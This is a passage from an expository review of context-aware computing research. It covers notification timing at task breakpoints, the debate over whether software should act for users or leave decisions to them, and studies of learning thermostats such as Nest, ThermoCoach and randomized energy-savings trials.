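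Finding breakpoints was difficult. When six new users marked the breakpoints in recordings of their own work, Oasis matched their marks on only 43% in programming and 40% in diagram drawing, and it was worse at telling the three sizes apart. After Iqbal and Bailey retrained it to ignore size, it found 59% and 52%. These errors matter less than they would in a system that makes emergency calls. If Oasis misses a breakpoint, the message arrives a little later, and if it detects one that isn't there, the message arrives at an ordinary moment, as it would have without Oasis.

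Sixteen students then used Oasis for about two hours each while they wrote a program or drew a diagram. Each got 16 notifications, some delivered immediately and some at the next breakpoint. Waiting for a breakpoint reduced frustration by 20% and reaction time by 25%, but delayed messages by about 90 seconds on average. The quicker reaction would make up for that delay only if people normally took at least six minutes to react. So the students were less frustrated, but they almost certainly saw the delayed messages later than they otherwise would have.

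The value of that exchange depends on the message. Half of the notifications were useful for the task, such as a pointer to example code, and the rest were general announcements. The students wanted the useful ones at the next small pause, while they were still working on the relevant part, and the announcements after they had left the task. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) concludes that a notification's content determines which kind of breakpoint suits it. Oasis does not read the content, so it relies on the application to choose the kind of breakpoint. A developer who profits from users' attention has a reason to mark every notification as urgent.

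Timing also affects whether programmers accept suggestions from coding assistants. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, cite a study in which better timing raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%. They found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation describes a meaningful estimate of how much an interruption would disrupt the user.

### Phones in daily life

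Phone users are often away from the keyboards and office microphones that can help predict whether they can be interrupted. Ho and Intille tested changes in physical activity as times to interrupt, using sensors on the body to detect when someone got up from a chair or began to walk. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* reports that people said they were significantly more receptive at these transitions than at random times. That paper itself examines the end of a period of phone use as a time to send notifications.

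In *Towards Attention-aware Adaptive Notification on Smart Phones*, Okoshi, Nozaki and colleagues applied the breakpoint idea to phones. Their software, Attelia, detects breakpoints in a person's phone use and delivers notifications at those moments. It needs no extra sensors or changes to other apps. In a 16-day trial with 30 people, the team reported that this timing reduced users' cognitive load by a third.

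Tadashi Okoshi's group at Keio University, which began working with the web portal Yahoo! Japan in January 2016, then tested the method on a much larger scale, using adaptive timing in the company's own product for 21 days with more than 680,000 users. *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) reports that users responded significantly faster to notifications, although delivery was delayed. This is far stronger evidence than a laboratory study that the method can work with ordinary users who pick up their phones for their own reasons.

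In *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones* (2019), Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda then examined whether the benefit would hold in a full product. According to Keio University's *Attention Management*, the new system did unexpectedly well even with breaking news, where a delay might seem most harmful. Yahoo! Japan then turned it on for all users of its Android app, more than 10 million people.

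A portal has good reason to measure response time, because it benefits when people open its notifications. Response time is a less direct measure of whether users benefit. If the software tends to choose moments when people already have the phone in their hands, they will open notifications sooner even if they would rather have been left alone. The 30-person trial measured the load on users, which is closer to their own interest, but it was far smaller.

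Yahoo! Japan could also control the timing of only its own notifications. If every app on a phone waited for the same breakpoint, their notifications would arrive together, and the first would end the pause that made the moment suitable.

### Free to talk, but to whom?

The office studies asked people to "rate your current interruptibility". The question did not specify a sender or a message, so each person had to imagine an interruption to rate, and they may have imagined very different ones. One researcher at the corporate laboratory gave a rating of 1 on 67 of 105 prompts, while a colleague in the same kind of job did so on only 4 of 104. The colleague may have been busier, or may have been thinking of longer interruptions. A rating of 5 could also mean different things, since Fogarty and colleagues noticed that the administrators sometimes said it calmly and sometimes curtly.

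*A Cognitive Meta-Analysis of Design Approaches to Interruptions in Intelligent Environments* (Oulasvirta and Salovaara, 2004) points out that a call from a dear friend is usually delightful, even in a meeting, and asks whether the effort to minimise interruptions is "a solution without a problem". That overstates the case, since Iqbal and Bailey's volunteers took much longer to resume work after badly timed interruptions. But the paper is right that interruptions can be welcome. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't record who is interrupting, so it misses that a person may want to hear from a friend but not from a salesman.

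The right decision about whether to interrupt a person can change even when the person's state does not. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes an assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace along with a burst of family messages about a school event. The warning should come first, unless the family messages say that one of the children has been injured and is on the way to hospital. A microphone or motion detector in the user's office could not distinguish these two cases.

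Hudson and colleagues studied only the state of the person to keep the problem manageable, and assumed that an application would separately judge how important each interruption was. Software can do some of this for email, where it has the text. Horvitz and others at Microsoft, for example, built a prototype called Priorities that classified messages by importance. Judging the importance of a phone call is much harder, because the phone has only the caller's number before anyone answers.

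The caller knows what the call is about, so Fogarty, Hudson and Lai wanted the phone to tell callers that the person seemed busy and let them choose between interrupting and leaving a message. Leaving this choice to callers calls for some caution, because observers of the Carnegie Mellon recordings erred heavily towards thinking that a stranger was free, even though they only imagined wanting to interrupt.

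Priorities and some later Microsoft systems weighed the value of a message against the disruption it would cause, which is closer to what a user would want than an estimate of interruptibility alone. But Iqbal and Bailey wrote in 2010 that nobody had shown empirically that interruptions were any less disruptive at the moments such systems chose.

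## Whether systems should act or leave the decision to the user

Some researchers objected to software making these decisions at all, however accurate the sensors. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards argued that sensors and software will always miss some of what matters about a person's situation, so a system should not simply act on that person's behalf. Both worked at Xerox PARC, where Schilit and colleagues had written their IF-THEN rules a few years earlier.

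### A call to someone in a room

Their main example is a context-aware building. Someone is dictating a document when a caller elsewhere in the building asks the system to find them and open a line. The system could connect the call at once, tell the caller that the person is working but available, ask the person's permission, or reply that the person is busy.

The right choice depends partly on information the building's system might have, such as whether the line carries video and whether the room is a bedroom or a library. It also depends on whether the document is a resignation letter, and on the person's mood, whether they are dressed and how they get on with the caller. Bellotti and Edwards conclude that only the person can decide.

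Bellotti and Edwards base their general argument on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's claim that people improvise. What someone does next depends on intentions, emotions, dislikes and misunderstandings that no designer can model accurately in advance. Asking people to keep the system informed doesn't solve this, because earlier studies had found that they forget to update even simple settings, such as whose calls they will accept. Bellotti and Edwards conclude that devices can act alone only where conditions are tightly limited and the right response is well defined. Even then, the engineering effort can be enormous. They point out that the Boeing 777, an airliner that can more or less fly itself, took 10,000 people four years to complete.

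On this view, even heating needs a person to control it, because a thermostat can measure the temperature but can't determine whether the room is too hot for the people in it. Someone back from a jog may find their usual setting stifling, and two people in one house may keep turning the dial in opposite directions. Companies later sold thermostats designed to make this judgment.

But the claim that people are unpredictable is too broad. Khalil and Connelly's students nearly always wanted silence in class, so a phone can set its ringer correctly in a lecture without a model of its owner's phobias. The argument is much stronger for the call in the building, where a wrong guess exposes one person to another.

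### Showing people what the system is doing

People can make the decision themselves only if they know what they are deciding about. Bellotti and Edwards therefore want systems to have intelligibility, the ability to show users what information the system has, how it got that information and what it is doing in response. An ordinary thermostat has some intelligibility because its dial shows the setting. If the room is sweltering and the setting is reasonable, the owner can work out that the air conditioner is broken. A hidden thermostat with no display might control the temperature equally well, but if the room overheated, its owner would not know what had gone wrong.

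One of the two had experienced the opposite at EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory, where a system called PEPYS recorded what people were doing and often made wrong inferences about it, without showing them anything. She took part in its evaluation and was surprised to learn that it had been tracking her movements before she volunteered.

Bellotti and Edwards were replying to an article by Dey, Salber and Abowd about the Context Toolkit, a set of reusable software parts for building context-aware applications. One part, called a widget, might report where someone is. Dey and Häkkilä (2008), in *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, explain that the location could come from a satellite receiver, an infrared badge or somebody typing it in, and the application would handle it the same way. This saves programmers a lot of work, but an application that has no record of how it got a fact can't explain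 that fact to its user.

Suppose an application automatically shares notes among people at the same conference session. Users might want to know whether it looks for other devices by infrared, which needs a clear line of sight, or by radio, which could also reach someone in the corridor. Bellotti and Edwards wanted designers to keep using reusable parts but be ready to change them so that users received such an explanation.

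They also wanted people to be accountable to one another. At Apple, a program played a sound whenever someone opened the shared folders on a user's computer. Some users who had shared their folders voluntarily were still disturbed to hear how often strangers looked through them.

### How much doubt is too much

Bellotti and Edwards write that people cannot trust systems to act for them, but their advice is less strict. When there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system may act if the user can easily correct it. When the doubt is significant, the system must ask for confirmation first. When it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice of actions. They accept that Microsoft Word's automatic corrections are usually right, and blame people's fury on how hard it is to stop or undo the wrong ones.

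Bellotti and Edwards's scheme is close to Horvitz's rule for LookOut, except that Horvitz's thresholds also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Taken literally, their scheme would let the building connect a call whenever its inference was nearly certain, however embarrassing an error would be. In practice, both approaches depend on how often a system can infer what a person wants with near certainty. Bellotti and Edwards thought that this would seldom be possible once other people were involved.

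### Letting the caller decide

At about the same time, an interaction designer proposed instead that software collect the facts and a person interpret them. In one example, someone who called Lee's mobile phone would first hear a recorded message that Lee had not moved for 45 minutes and was somewhere dim and noisy. The caller could then go ahead with the call or leave a message, and would bear some responsibility for the choice.

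The designer reasoned that a person knows at once what a theater is and how to behave in it, while a phone has only a few measurements. Adding rules can only partly make up for this. A car that locks its doors whenever the engine is running will shut out a driver who gets out to buy a newspaper. A new rule could make the car wait until there is weight in the driver's seat, but then a dog sitting there could trigger the locks. Each added rule also makes the car's behavior harder to understand.

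In *Improving the match between callers and receivers*, Avrahami, Gergle and colleagues tested a version of this idea in an online simulation. Twenty-six people played receivers, imagining themselves at home or in the office, alone or with others. They chose between a call and a voice mail for each of 16 messages from a colleague, such as news of a parcel in the mailroom or of a sick child being sent home from school. Another 52 people played callers and made the same choice. Some callers knew nothing about the receiver's situation, and others knew where the receiver was, whether anyone else was there, or both.

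The receivers wanted a call 61.5% of the time when they were alone and 35.9% when they were not. Callers with any of this information matched the receivers' wishes significantly better than callers with none. But callers overall chose to ring about 60% of the time, while receivers wanted a call only about 50% of the time. Both groups rated the messages equally urgent, so the disagreement seems to come from the caller being the one who wants to talk. The real gap was probably wider, because the researchers left out four callers who chose to ring every time.

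Callers judged poorly in one of the situations where their judgment mattered most. When they knew that a colleague was in the office with other people, their choices differed from the receivers' wishes by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 16 points for callers who knew only that the colleague was alone.

In a second experiment, 12 more callers knew only whether the colleague's ringer was on or off, and they also did much better than callers with no information. This is surprising, because nobody had mentioned a ringer to the receivers, so the setting could not have revealed anything about what they wanted. The most likely explanation is that any reminder of the other person's situation makes callers more considerate. If so, the recording about Lee might help even when the sensors are wrong. But the effect might wear off in callers who hear such a recording every day, which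 a task of about ten minutes would not show.

Unlike automatic silencing, the recording would also reduce Lee's privacy by revealing something about Lee's location to every caller, including strangers. Avrahami and colleagues thought the ringer setting was the least sensitive thing to share, but it is useful only if people remember to change it.

### Context as something people create

Bellotti and Edwards had said that sensors miss some of the relevant facts. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, made the deeper objection that context is not a collection of facts.

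Dourish finds four assumptions behind definitions like Dey and Abowd's: context is information that software can store, a designer can list in advance what belongs to it, the list stays the same every time an activity takes place, and the activity happens within the context but is separate from it. He rejects all four. He argues that a thing becomes context through its relation to what people are doing, so what counts as context can change while they are doing it.

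His example is a conversation about a book. The place where the two people are talking is in the background until one of them says it is too public and suggests moving. The place then becomes the topic of conversation, although nothing that a position sensor measures has changed. In this account, people produce context together as they go along.

The same thing could happen in a meeting if a manager begins by telling everyone that her daughter's school may ring. A ringing phone then means something different to the people in the room, even though the levels of speech, noise and movement are the same as they were last week. Software that understood speech could pick up the announcement, but a raised eyebrow at the right moment might convey the same thing. A designer can't list every such cue beforehand.

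Dourish wants software to show how it works and let people judge what that means for the task at hand. A laptop, for instance, connects through different networks at the office, at home and on the road, and normally hides the change. Its owner wants to know whether the connection is secure enough for what they are about to do. Dourish's group was working on ways to show a computer's security settings visually so that people could make that judgment. His proposal closely resembles intelligibility, but it gives designers no step-by-step guidance, and such a display would not determine whether a phone should ring.

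If Dourish is right, no list of contextual facts will ever be complete. An incomplete list can still be useful, because a phone can learn its owner's ringer habits without understanding the situation as people do. But Barkhuus's doctoral dissertation, *The Context Gap*, suggests that so few context-aware applications had left the laboratory partly because what sensors represent differs from how people see their own situation.

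### Asking when the evidence is ambiguous

The people who built these systems did not think inference had to be perfect. Dey and Jennifer Mankoff handled uncertain inferences through mediation, in which software keeps several possible interpretations open and lets the user choose the right one. In 2002, they and other colleagues extended the Context Toolkit to support this. One demonstration was an in/out board that guessed who had come through the door and let that person correct the guess. They recommended choosing the default guess carefully so that people would seldom have to step in.

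Mediation partly answers the complaint that the toolkit hid its uncertainty. It works well at a front door, where the person is already there and can easily reply, but badly for phone calls. Avrahami and colleagues note that filtering calls becomes an interruption itself when people have to decide about each one.

If the invented phone from the first section asked its owner each time before going silent, it would avoid 18 wrong silences but disturb the owner during the 16 meeting calls it had correctly detected. To avoid those disturbances, it would have to ask at another time, such as the start of the meeting, or ask the caller instead.

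Mediation also depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. If the same phone wrongly inferred with high confidence that there was no meeting, it would let the call ring without asking. Dey and Mankoff's method also establishes only what is happening, not what the user wants done about it. In 2008 Dey and Häkkilä still listed handling uncertainty and inferring human intent among the problems that general toolkits had not solved.

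### Less control, but a preference for automation

Much of this argument was about what users would tolerate, which Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey studied in 2003. According to Dey and Häkkilä, participants learned about mobile services, some real and some hypothetical. Every day they reported how they would have used each service, whether it would have been useful and what reservations they had. The researchers interviewed them at the end.

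Three groups of participants considered different versions of the same services. In the first version, users would set up the services themselves. In the second, the services reported changes in context and the user decided what to do. In the third, the services acted automatically. With a phone's ringer, for example, the first group would set a rule for lectures, the second would get a message that a lecture had started, and the third would have a phone that went quiet unprompted.

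Barkhuus and Dey had expected people to like the first version best. Nova, in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, quotes their finding that participants in the context-aware groups felt less in control but still preferred those services to setting things up themselves. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a large degree of autonomy from an application if it is useful enough to make up for the lost control.

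The result counts against the idea that people will reject a system for acting on its own. It also suggests that leaving the decision to users, as Bellotti and Edwards advised, does not by itself make them feel in control. The second group made every decision and still felt less in control than people who had chosen their settings in advance.

The study is weak evidence about how people would respond to such services in daily use. Each group saw a different version, so the preference comes from comparing groups, and the daily reports do not show anyone choosing automation over the alternatives. More importantly, participants only imagined the services, and imagined them working as described. They never experienced an error, such as missing a call from a hospital because the phone mistook dinner for a meeting. Barkhuus and Dey warned that people who liked the automatic services at first might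 become frustrated and turn them off.

People's forecasts can also be too pessimistic, as the Georgia Tech experiment with unrequested suggestions indicated. A short study of imagined services can reveal first reactions and worries, but only long everyday use can show whether people keep a service switched on. Dey and Häkkilä acknowledged in 2008 that much of the field's research still relied on hypothetical or simulated systems because few people had real ones. They also said the evidence that context makes applications more helpful was anecdotal.

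Participants did not know how they would tell that a service was acting for them, what it was doing or why. They feared that phone companies and others would track them. They also expected that several such services running at once would compete for their attention while they were busy with something else.

### Do explanations help?

In 2009 Brian Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested whether explanations could deal with the first of these worries. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's decisions with different kinds of automatic explanation, and measured how well people understood the system. People understood the system better and trusted it more when they were told why it had done something, but understood it less well when they were told why it had not done something else.

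For a phone that silences itself in meetings, a "why" explanation might be that it went silent because it detected steady conversation and little movement. A "why not" explanation might be that it kept ringing because the room was too quiet for a meeting. "Why not" explanations may be harder to learn from, but an owner is likely to want one after the phone rings during a meeting.

An accurate explanation will sometimes reveal that the system was uncertain. Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, doubted that sensor-based systems would ever be perfectly reliable, and tested whether telling users how confident the system was would help. A later controlled study examined explanations in two applications, one using location and the other sound. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application that was very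 certain, but worsened them when the application showed that it was unsure, even though it behaved appropriately.

This gives developers a reason to hide the system's uncertainty, at least if they judge explanations by how much users like the product. But lower trust is sometimes correct. If the owner of the phone in the first section learns how often it goes silent by mistake and starts checking for missed calls, the owner understands it well. A fairer test of an explanation is whether people override the system more often when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Bellotti and Edwards's three strategies also suggest a simpler remedy, which is for an application that uncertain to ask the user before acting rather than report its uncertainty afterward.

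## Homes that learn heating and lighting from their occupants

Bellotti and Edwards thought that even heating needed a person in charge. Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, had already turned his own home into a test of whether software could learn to control the heating and lighting from what the occupant did. Heating suits this kind of learning better than phone calls do because many people keep a weekly routine, they change the temperature often enough to provide evidence, and an hour at the wrong setting usually does little harm.

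### A house that put a price on discomfort

In *The Neural Network House*, Mozer gave the work of programming as one reason home automation had never caught on, since people who did not want to program a video recorder were unlikely to program a whole house. Mozer wanted the house to program itself by observing how its occupants lived. The Adaptive House, as it later became known, had more than 75 sensors for temperature, light, sound, movement and other things, and its computer controlled the heating, hot water, lights and ventilation.

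The lighting system needed very fast predictions because lights had to come on before someone walked into a dark room. A neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) used recent movement to predict which parts of the house would be occupied two seconds later. Other software chose how brightly to light them. It learned by trial and error to minimize a combined measure of electricity use and the occupant's discomfort, which it recorded whenever the occupant changed the lights by hand. This let the software learn without asking questions, but it could not distinguish an occupant who put up with a dim room from one who liked the room dim.

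A furnace takes much longer to act than a lamp, so the heating software had to plan further ahead. In *The Neurothermostat*, Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier describe a controller that planned two hours ahead in ten-minute steps, with the furnace either on or off in each. It searched for the sequence with the lowest expected cost, carried out the first step, and planned again with new data.

To compare sequences, the software needed a single unit for gas and discomfort. The furnace cost about 71 cents an hour to run. For discomfort, Mozer and colleagues imagined someone trying to work for a day in a house 5°C colder than they wanted, and multiplied the hours of work that person would lose by a wage of $28 an hour. With the settings they used, discomfort in an occupied house costs this many dollars an hour:

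$$\frac{28L}{24}\times\frac{\max(0,\;|22.5-T|-1)^2}{25}$$

Here $L$ is the number of working hours lost, $T$ is the indoor temperature in degrees Celsius, and 22.5 is the temperature the occupant wants. A difference of up to one degree costs nothing, and beyond that the cost rises with the square of the excess. If $L$ is one hour, an hour at 19.5°C costs 19 cents and an hour at 17.5°C costs 75 cents, slightly more than an hour of heating. Discomfort in an empty house costs nothing, so if there is a 50% chance that someone will be home, the expected cost falls from 75 cents to 37. Horvitz's rule for LookOut also weighs outcomes by their probability, but uses utilities instead of dollars.

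The controller therefore needed to predict when someone would be home. It combined a table of the occupant's usual hours with a neural network that used the day of the week and recent comings and goings. It was tested on invented schedules against the assumption that nothing would change. Its squared error was 98% lower on perfectly regular schedules and 26% lower on the most irregular ones.

Mozer and colleagues then used eight months of records of one resident's real comings and goings, training the software on five months at a time and testing it on the month after. They compared the average daily cost of heating and discomfort with that of three simpler methods:

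| Heating method | Cost per day if $L$ is 1 hour | Cost per day if $L$ is 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software that predicts occupancy | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5°C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Lower temperature whenever the house is empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer set to the resident's usual working hours | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The predictive software was about 10% cheaper than the best alternative in both cases. The timer did worse than heating the house all day, presumably because the resident was often at home while the heat was turned down.

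Mozer and colleagues used real data on when the resident came and went, but they simulated the heating. In the simulation, it was always 0°C outside, the software had a perfect model of the house, and the resident always wanted 22.5°C and felt exactly as much discomfort as the formula predicted. The results are good evidence that software can predict when someone will be home, but no evidence that it can learn what temperature that person wants, because the researchers supplied that temperature.

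Mozer also adapted to the house. When he worked late, he knew it would be heating itself for his return, and he felt he should go home. If he did, his hours became more regular, which made the software's predictions more accurate even though the software itself had not improved. Few other people would keep to a schedule to help their heating system predict when they will be home.

### The first Nest thermostat

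The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning, according to Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*. It cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Programmable thermostats had been a disappointment, and Pisharoty's *ThermoCoach* lists several reasons why people did not get the most out of them, including hard-to-use controls and a poor understanding of how heating and cooling systems work.

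The Nest had two automatic features. Auto-Schedule built a weekly schedule from the changes people made to the temperature. It produced the first version in about a week and kept adjusting it. If the thermostat's built-in motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours, Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature that the user had chosen for an empty home. Users could turn off either feature.

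Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes early trials in which the thermostat assumed that people wanted to save energy and turned the heating down to temperatures they had never set. Users were unhappy with the result. The company also tried starting everyone on a default schedule, but people made such large corrections that they wasted more energy than if they had started with no schedule. The Nest therefore started with a blank schedule and used only temperatures its owner had chosen.

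### The visiting daughter

Between February and September 2012, Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman of the University of Michigan interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

In February, one man said his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to visit and disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat learned the lower setting as part of the daily routine, and the man told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

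The family wanted to keep a guest comfortable for a few days, and their own preference had not changed. But the first Nest built its schedule only from when people adjusted the temperature and what they set it to. It had no data on who was in the house, and its owners had no convenient way to mark a change as temporary.

The family with the guest wanted their Nest to disregard what they had done, but another participant had the opposite complaint. He called his Nest "arrogant" because it would not stay at 75°F (24°C) for an evening after he set it.

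A designer could make a thermostat wait for several similar changes before it learns anything. If it waited for three, it would ignore a single dinner party, but it would still wrongly learn from a guest who stayed for two weeks, and it would take longer to learn a real change of habit. Nest's 2014 redesign instead made the thermostat more responsive after the first few weeks. In the company's example, an owner who had liked 72°F at nine in the morning began turning it down to 69°F. The new software moved the schedule to 69°F, while the old software would have missed the change. Software that adapts more readily may also be more likely to learn from a long visit.

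Nest tested the redesign in a six-week trial. It told all the participants that they had a new version, but only half did. Those with the new software changed the temperature 8% less often and edited the schedule 31% less often. In a survey afterward, 46% of them preferred the new version, but so did 36% of the people who still had the old one. The company does not report how many people took part or whether the differences were statistically significant.

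### Working around the thermostat

Auto-Away mistook occupied homes for empty ones and empty homes for occupied ones. One man in Yang and Newman's study was working at home when he noticed it getting warm. The thermostat had switched to its away setting and let the temperature rise to about 80°F (27°C). He turned Auto-Away off, but was so unsure whether this had worked that he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but did not turn it back on.

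In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away at some point failed to start when everyone was out, and the system heated or cooled an empty home. One woman discovered that it had not worked for several days in the hottest week, and programmed a schedule instead. Another household had often pressed the thermostat to show that they were still at home, and suspected that this had taught it never to switch to away. Months later they decided that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement. The Nest had little of what Bellotti and Edwards called intelligibility, so its owners had to guess which explanation was right.

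Several people changed their behavior to improve what the Nest thermostat learned. One man adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and got a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and then limited himself to three changes a day. When he later deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had learned, it seemed to stop learning altogether, and he assumed this was his fault. Another man programmed the schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it when they went out.

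These workarounds made the evidence harder to interpret. Someone who thinks of each adjustment as training the software may leave the temperature alone when they are uncomfortable, to avoid teaching it the wrong thing.

Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a steady temperature, which an ordinary programmable thermostat could also have handled. One household gave up on the Nest entirely. Most participants were still satisfied with it overall, mainly because it was attractive and they could control it from a phone.

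Of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostats, 18 were men, and most participants were well off and good with technology. They may have been more patient with the thermostats' faults than other buyers would be. But people who play with a new gadget for fun also give it unusually confusing data to learn from, so a learning thermostat might work better in a home where nobody is interested in it.

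The first of Yang and Newman's three proposals is exception flagging, which would let people mark a change that the software should not learn. It would have solved the problem of the visiting daughter if the family had remembered to use it. Yang and Newman acknowledge that people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, and that it is unclear when to ask them about it later.

The second, incidental intelligibility, would give people small explanations while they use the thermostat for something else. For example, someone who turned the temperature down might see that the change would apply every Tuesday. Most owners wanted to understand the Nest only after something had gone wrong, so they were unlikely to study a separate explanation in advance. Yang and Newman note that Mozer had drawn a similar conclusion from the Adaptive House, that such a home must help its occupants understand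 it well enough to cope when it fails.

The third is constrained engagement, in which the software relies on people for occasional, considered input but needs little of their attention. Yang and Newman thought the Nest already did this fairly well. It displayed a history of when the heating or cooling had run, and one man who saw that his air conditioner ran for ten or more hours a day raised the temperature setting by one degree. The air conditioner then ran for six or seven hours a day, although a change in the weather could account for some of the difference. Most people paid less attention to the history once the novelty wore off.

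### Suggesting a schedule instead

Software can also use sensor data to suggest a schedule and leave the decision to the occupants. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Michigan, including Yang, Newman and Pisharoty, built a system called ThermoCoach to do this. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, by Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, describes how it worked and what its users thought of it.

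ThermoCoach used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate how likely a home was to be occupied at each time of day. It then emailed the household three possible schedules alongside the current one. All three kept the household's usual temperatures when people tended to be in and saved energy when they tended to be out, but the energy-saving periods differed in length. The email predicted that one schedule would save 5% and barely change comfort, another would save 7% but might decrease comfort slightly, and the third would save 10% but decrease comfort. People could start a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

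The ThermoCoach study compared three groups of homes with Nest thermostats over 12 weeks in the summer of 2014. One group programmed their thermostats by hand, another used Nest's Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away features, and the third programmed theirs by hand and also received an email from ThermoCoach suggesting schedules. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that only programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group that used Nest's automatic features. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a suggested schedule, and six of those eight previously had no energy-saving periods in their schedules.

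Thirteen homes are too few to show much, because one family's two-week holiday or new air conditioner could noticeably change its group's average. The researchers distributed more than 27,000 flyers and door hangers, and 36 households completed the interviews, 25 of them with a master's degree or doctorate. People who volunteer for such a study are probably more willing than most to read an email about their thermostat.

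The comparison also does not isolate the effect of suggesting instead of acting. ThermoCoach had more sensors than the Nest and designed its schedules to save energy, while Auto-Schedule learned whatever temperatures people chose. The study did not test a version of ThermoCoach that put its middle schedule into effect without asking. Such a version might have saved more, because it would have changed all 13 homes instead of eight, or it might have annoyed the other five households enough that they switched it off.

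Its interviews give some reasons to prefer suggestions. Participants liked weighing comfort against savings themselves, and they could correct a schedule for things the sensors had missed, such as a pet at home during the day or their preferred sleeping temperature. One participant appreciated ThermoCoach because "somebody was thinking for me", which is much the same benefit Auto-Schedule was supposed to provide.

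### How much energy smart thermostats save

In its 2014 paper, Nest Labs claimed much larger savings from its redesigned Auto-Schedule: 23.1% on cooling and 19.5% on heating. These figures come from the company's own simulation, which compared Auto-Schedule with a thermostat held day and night at the owner's 90th percentile temperature. For heating, that is at least as warm as the owner's actual setting 90% of the time. Some people do leave their thermostats on one setting, but anyone who already turns the heating down at night would save less by switching to a Nest.

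The simulation used records from owners who had turned off Auto-Schedule soon after installing the thermostat. Nest chose them because their temperature changes would reflect their preferences rather than reactions to a learned schedule. The choice was sensible, but it means the simulation leaves out how people would have reacted to the schedule and relies on people who had already rejected the feature.

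By 2019, Nest's website was advertising savings of 10 to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, trace this claim to an internal study of people in an energy-monitoring program, which compared early Nest buyers with people who had not bought one. The early buyers may have been keener to save energy, or had other changes under way at home, so the thermostat may not have caused the difference.

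Brandon and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning thermostats at random. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,385 California households, recruited in places such as shopping malls and markets. They offered about half the households a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and 73% of those households got one. The rest kept their old thermostats. The researchers then analyzed 18 months of meter readings, including more than 16 million hourly readings of electricity use.

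The table shows the estimated effect on homes that installed the thermostat. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors, and the last column shows what engineering estimates used in California had predicted for these homes.

| | Estimated effect on use | 95% range | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −0.1% | −3.9% to +3.7% | −1.3% |
| Natural gas | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% | −4.0% |

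The experiments therefore showed no sign of savings. They rule out the predicted saving on gas, but not a saving of 1 or 2% on electricity. Their figures cover a home's total energy use, while Nest's cover only heating and cooling, so a 10% saving on cooling would be a much smaller percentage of the electricity bill.

The results also do not directly test the Nest's learning, because people programmed the Honeywell thermostat themselves, by phone or on the device, and it did not build a schedule from their behavior. It did learn how quickly the home warmed and cooled, and showed people how their settings compared with those of similar households.

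Brandon and colleagues looked for an explanation in almost four million records from 372 of the thermostats. Nearly everyone had programmed a schedule, usually on the first day, and the typical settings were close to what the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules an average of 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy, by making the house warmer than planned in winter and cooler in summer.

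In the Northern California experiment, the 10% of households that most often overrode their schedules used about 32% more gas than the homes without a smart thermostat. Households that programmed more temperature changes than the median used 8% less. Brandon and colleagues conclude that people's behavior canceled out the savings, but they caution against reading this comparison as cause and effect. For example, a family in a drafty house will probably override its thermostat more and burn more gas. The old thermostats in the other homes kept no records, so it is unknown whether people with smart thermostats adjusted the temperature more than they would have with old ones.

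### Automation that people rarely overrode

An experiment in Ontario had a very different result. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied 2,133 thermostats from the Canadian company ecobee that their owners had used for at least a year. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at certain times of day. In summer 2019 the highest price applied from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays.

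That August, ecobee introduced a feature that cooled a home before the price of electricity rose, then let it get 1 to 4°F warmer than its owner's usual setting while the price was high. Owners had to switch the feature on and enter the type of electricity rate they paid. They could set how aggressively it worked on a scale from 1 to 5. The company encouraged 1,319 randomly chosen owners to sign up and did not contact the other 814. About 80% of those it encouraged enrolled, but many did not complete the questions about their electricity rate, so the price feature became active in only about 367 homes.

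Blonz and colleagues used the random encouragement to estimate the feature's effect in homes where it was active. The feature raised the temperature setting by an average of 1.7°F (0.9°C) during the expensive hours. Air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes in each of those hours, an 88% reduction. That saved a household only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, but similar cuts in electricity use across many homes would noticeably reduce demand on power stations on summer afternoons.

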